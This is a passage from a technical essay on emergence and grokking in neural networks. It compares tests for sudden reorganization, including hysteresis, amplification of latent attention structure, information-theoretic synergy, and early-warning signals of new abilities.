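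The ungrokking experiments suggest that a network's training history matters, but they don't show that there is a barrier. Varma and colleagues recommend ungrokking as a faster way to find where training from random weights would end. This works only if both methods lead to the same place, which a test for hysteresis would have to check.

The test's main weakness is that slow learning can look like hysteresis for a very long time, as in the semi-grokking run that paused for 10 million steps. A constant gap between two groups of networks therefore does not show a barrier without an estimate of how long learning should take.

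### Structure that is present but too weak

Before a jump, a head may already favour the right position, but by too little to affect the output. One can test for this by freezing the weights of an earlier snapshot and multiplying all of the head's attention scores by the same number greater than 1, which is equivalent to lowering the softmax temperature. The table shows the results of this test for the single-head model, where the right position has 999 competitors and the switch comes at about t = 1,013.

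| Time | Score of the right position | Attention weight | Multiplier needed for a 90% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | None is enough |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.1% | 86 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.2% | 13 |
| 900 | 2.27 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.75 | 10.4% | 1.9 |

Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes how strongly the head attends to each position but not the order of the scores. If the head then attends to the right position, the earlier snapshot must already have ranked that position first.

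Attention patching, as in the Pythia experiment, does supply that information, because it copies the later network's pattern into the earlier one. If patching succeeds, the pattern was missing or too weak, but the result doesn't show which. Gopalani and Hu's scaling has a similar limitation, because they multiplied only the weights on the correct positions, which they knew in advance. They also did this during training instead of in a frozen snapshot. They measured attention moving towards those positions during the plateau, so the amplification test might well succeed there, but they did not run it.

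In a real head, the wrong positions would not all have a score of exactly zero. If their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest of the 999 will typically be about 0.97. The right position's score overtakes it at about t = 620, almost 400 units of time before the switch. Before then, amplification would usually make the head attend to a wrong position, but afterward a large enough multiplier would make it attend to the right one.

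One can do the same with a circuit's contribution to the logits. In the earlier example with two competing circuits, the generalizing circuit adds 2.5 logits at step 250, but it has to overcome an average lead of 5, and test accuracy is zero. Tripling its contribution to 7.5 would make nearly every answer correct.

Restricted loss, from the study by Nanda and colleagues, is close to this test because keeping only the generalizing circuit's part of the logits ranks the answers the same way as amplifying that part without limit. The early fall in restricted loss is therefore good evidence of a latent circuit.

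But choosing the frequencies from the end of training gives the test of an earlier snapshot some information about the final network, since there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 available. A fair control would apply the same test to random sets of five frequencies in the same snapshot.

Failure is harder to interpret than success because the pattern may be absent, or the later layers may not yet be able to use it, as in the matrix-completion network that gained nothing from fully trained attention weights. Success can also mislead if a researcher tries many heads and multipliers until one works, so it is important to report how many were tried and the smallest multiplier that worked.

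### Information that only the whole carries

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a criterion for emergence that does not depend on how a test is scored. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry *synergistic* information about a relevant outcome, meaning information available from the parts together but not from any part alone. Information available from several parts separately is *redundant*, and information available from only one is *unique*.

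The induction task from the clamping experiments is an example. Suppose the two labels are always A and B, in random order. The answer depends on which label comes first and on whether the third image matches the first or the second. Either fact alone leaves both answers equally likely, so it provides zero bits of information about the answer. Together the two facts determine the answer, providing one bit, all of it synergistic.

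A network that solves the task has to combine the two facts, whether it learned to do so suddenly or gradually. The networks that learned smoothly because parts of the circuit were clamped also solved it. Synergy can therefore show that a computation combines its parts, but not that the network learned it suddenly.

Measuring synergy over time doesn't fully avoid thresholded readout either. When the network's accuracy on this task rises from 50 to 60 percent, its answers carry only 0.03 bits about the right answer. They carry 0.19 bits at 75 percent, 0.53 at 90 percent, and 0.92 at 99 percent. Even if accuracy improved steadily, synergy in the answers would rise slowly at first and then faster.

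The amount of synergy also depends on how one defines redundancy. One common definition is the smaller of the amounts of information that the two parts provide separately. Riedl and Rosas work through the example of an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the inputs are fair and random, together they provide 0.81 bits about the output, and each alone provides 0.31. The common definition therefore gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Another method, which measures how much one can reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input, gives only 0.31 bits of synergy.

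Whether there is any synergy sometimes depends on the definition. Suppose two fair, independent coins are flipped and the outcome is the pair of results. Each coin provides one bit about the pair, and together they provide two. The common definition counts one bit as redundant, although the coins share no information, so it must count another as synergistic. There is no synergy under a definition that treats each coin's result as unique information.

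Synergy also depends on how the system is divided into parts. If both inputs of a gate are treated as a single part, that part carries all the information and the synergy disappears. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine which parts, outcome, timescale or measure of redundancy to use. They recommend reporting these choices and checking alternatives. They also warn that synergy in a system's behaviour does not imply that its mechanism involves equally complex interactions.

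Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used a related measure to study grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU units to add modulo 97, with five runs per setting. They sorted the units into ten clusters and calculated the O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. It is +1 bit for three copies of one coin toss, and −1 bit for two independent tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. Clauw et al. searched subsets of the ten clusters for the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy.

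With weak weight decay, redundancy was high at first. Synergy then rose, fell and rose again. As test accuracy increased, synergy fell and redundancy rose. Clauw and colleagues interpret this last phase as the network removing unnecessary interactions after finding a general solution.

Riedl and Rosas predict an abrupt shift from redundancy to synergy at the jump itself, and describe these results as partial support. The support is weaker than that, because synergy rose before the jump and fell during it. In addition, the O-information in this experiment measures how clusters of hidden units relate to one another, without reference to the right answer, so it can't show that the synergy was about the relevant outcome, as their criterion requires.

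Clauw and colleagues also extracted highly synergistic groups of units and trained them alone. With strong weight decay, such a group grokked sooner than the full network. But in the networks where synergy led directly to generalization, the remaining units performed similarly to the synergistic group. The researchers call the findings preliminary and suggest that better clustering is needed.

Riedl and Rosas cite measurements by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of synergy between pairs of attention heads in several families of language models. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers and absent from networks with random weights. Removing synergistic heads also harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones did. The comparison of trained with untrained networks shows that training produces synergy between heads, but not whether it appears suddenly.

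### Where the criteria disagree

The table separates the copy head, where the amount of data varies, from attention patterns that form during a single training run.

| Criterion | Softmax copy head as data increase | Attention during training | Grokking of modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred state jumps | Yes in theory; measurements fit but leave a gap at the jump | Does not apply to a single run | Transition favoured over crossover; jump unresolved |
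| Feedback | Untested | Yes, from fixing or scaling parts | Likely; untested by freezing a circuit |
| Hysteresis | Predicted in a narrow range; untested | Untested | History matters; barrier not shown |
| Latent structure | Untested | Likely; amplification untested | Yes, from restricted loss; amplifying a frozen snapshot untested |
| Synergy | Untested | Present in trained models; timing untested | Rises before the jump; link to the right answer untested |

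The same mechanism can meet some of the criteria and not others. Linear attention can show feedback during training, even though its preferred amount of copying never jumps in Lavie and colleagues' theory. In the race between circuits, amplification reveals latent structure well before accuracy rises, although there is no feedback.

A network can also have a jump without lasting hysteresis if the noise is strong enough to carry it across the barrier. A network without a jump may seem to show hysteresis because it learns slowly. An event called a reorganization because it passes one test may therefore fail the others.

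### Whether a sudden ability gives warning

Lavie and colleagues conclude from the first criterion that copying under softmax has "no precursor signal", which makes its onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In linear attention, however, fluctuations grow before the second-order transition and could serve as a warning.

This claim is stronger than their theory supports. In the formula for softmax, the preferred score advantage of the previous token rises from 0.04 with 100 training sequences to 0.35 just before the jump at 280. The spread between networks around this preferred value grows by roughly half, to about 0.06. Someone who trained several networks at each data size could detect both changes. An appendix to the paper makes the weaker claim that the order parameter need not give a smooth warning.

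But neither change would reveal the size of the jump or exactly when it will come. The preferred state jumps when a second minimum becomes deeper than the first, and measuring networks near the first minimum doesn't show how deep the second one is. The growing spread is a sign that the first minimum is becoming less stable, but it doesn't become fully unstable until about 303 sequences. So only a narrower claim holds, that networks trained on too little data may show that something is changing without showing that a very different solution is about to become preferable.

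This does not conflict with progress measures, which follow one network through training. A researcher could track the attention of a softmax copy head as it trains on 400 sequences, even if networks trained on 250 showed little sign that it would learn to copy. The difference matters for monitoring because predicting the next model's abilities from earlier models is a different problem from predicting what the current model will learn in its next thousand steps.

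Progress measures have their own problem, because researchers usually construct them after the fact. Barez and colleagues point out that a typical study analyses the finished mechanism and then looks for it in saved snapshots. The measure used by Gopalani and Hu, for example, depends on knowing the right attention pattern. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals is retrospective.

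Studying only successful runs also hides false alarms. Suppose that 10 percent of runs acquire an ability, and that an internal signal appears beforehand in 90 percent of those runs. If the signal also appears in 30 percent of the runs that never acquire the ability, only one in four runs with the signal will acquire it. A study of only the successful runs would miss this because it would find just the 90 percent figure.

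The O-information avoids part of this problem because researchers can calculate it without knowing the final circuit. Clauw and colleagues found an early peak in synergy in settings that later led to grokking, and lower synergy when weight decay was so strong that the network never grokked. But they compared only a few settings, and did so after seeing the results. They say the idea still needs to be checked with statistical tests and on more models. In a prospective test, researchers would fix the measure and the threshold for predicting grokking, then record predictions for new runs before knowing the outcomes.

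Some methods can forecast the abilities of larger models from smaller ones without looking inside either. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Fine-tuning resembles amplification, but it can also teach the model something new, so an ability that appears after fine-tuning was not necessarily latent. The method does show that the next model's abilities can be predictable even when small models perform poorly.
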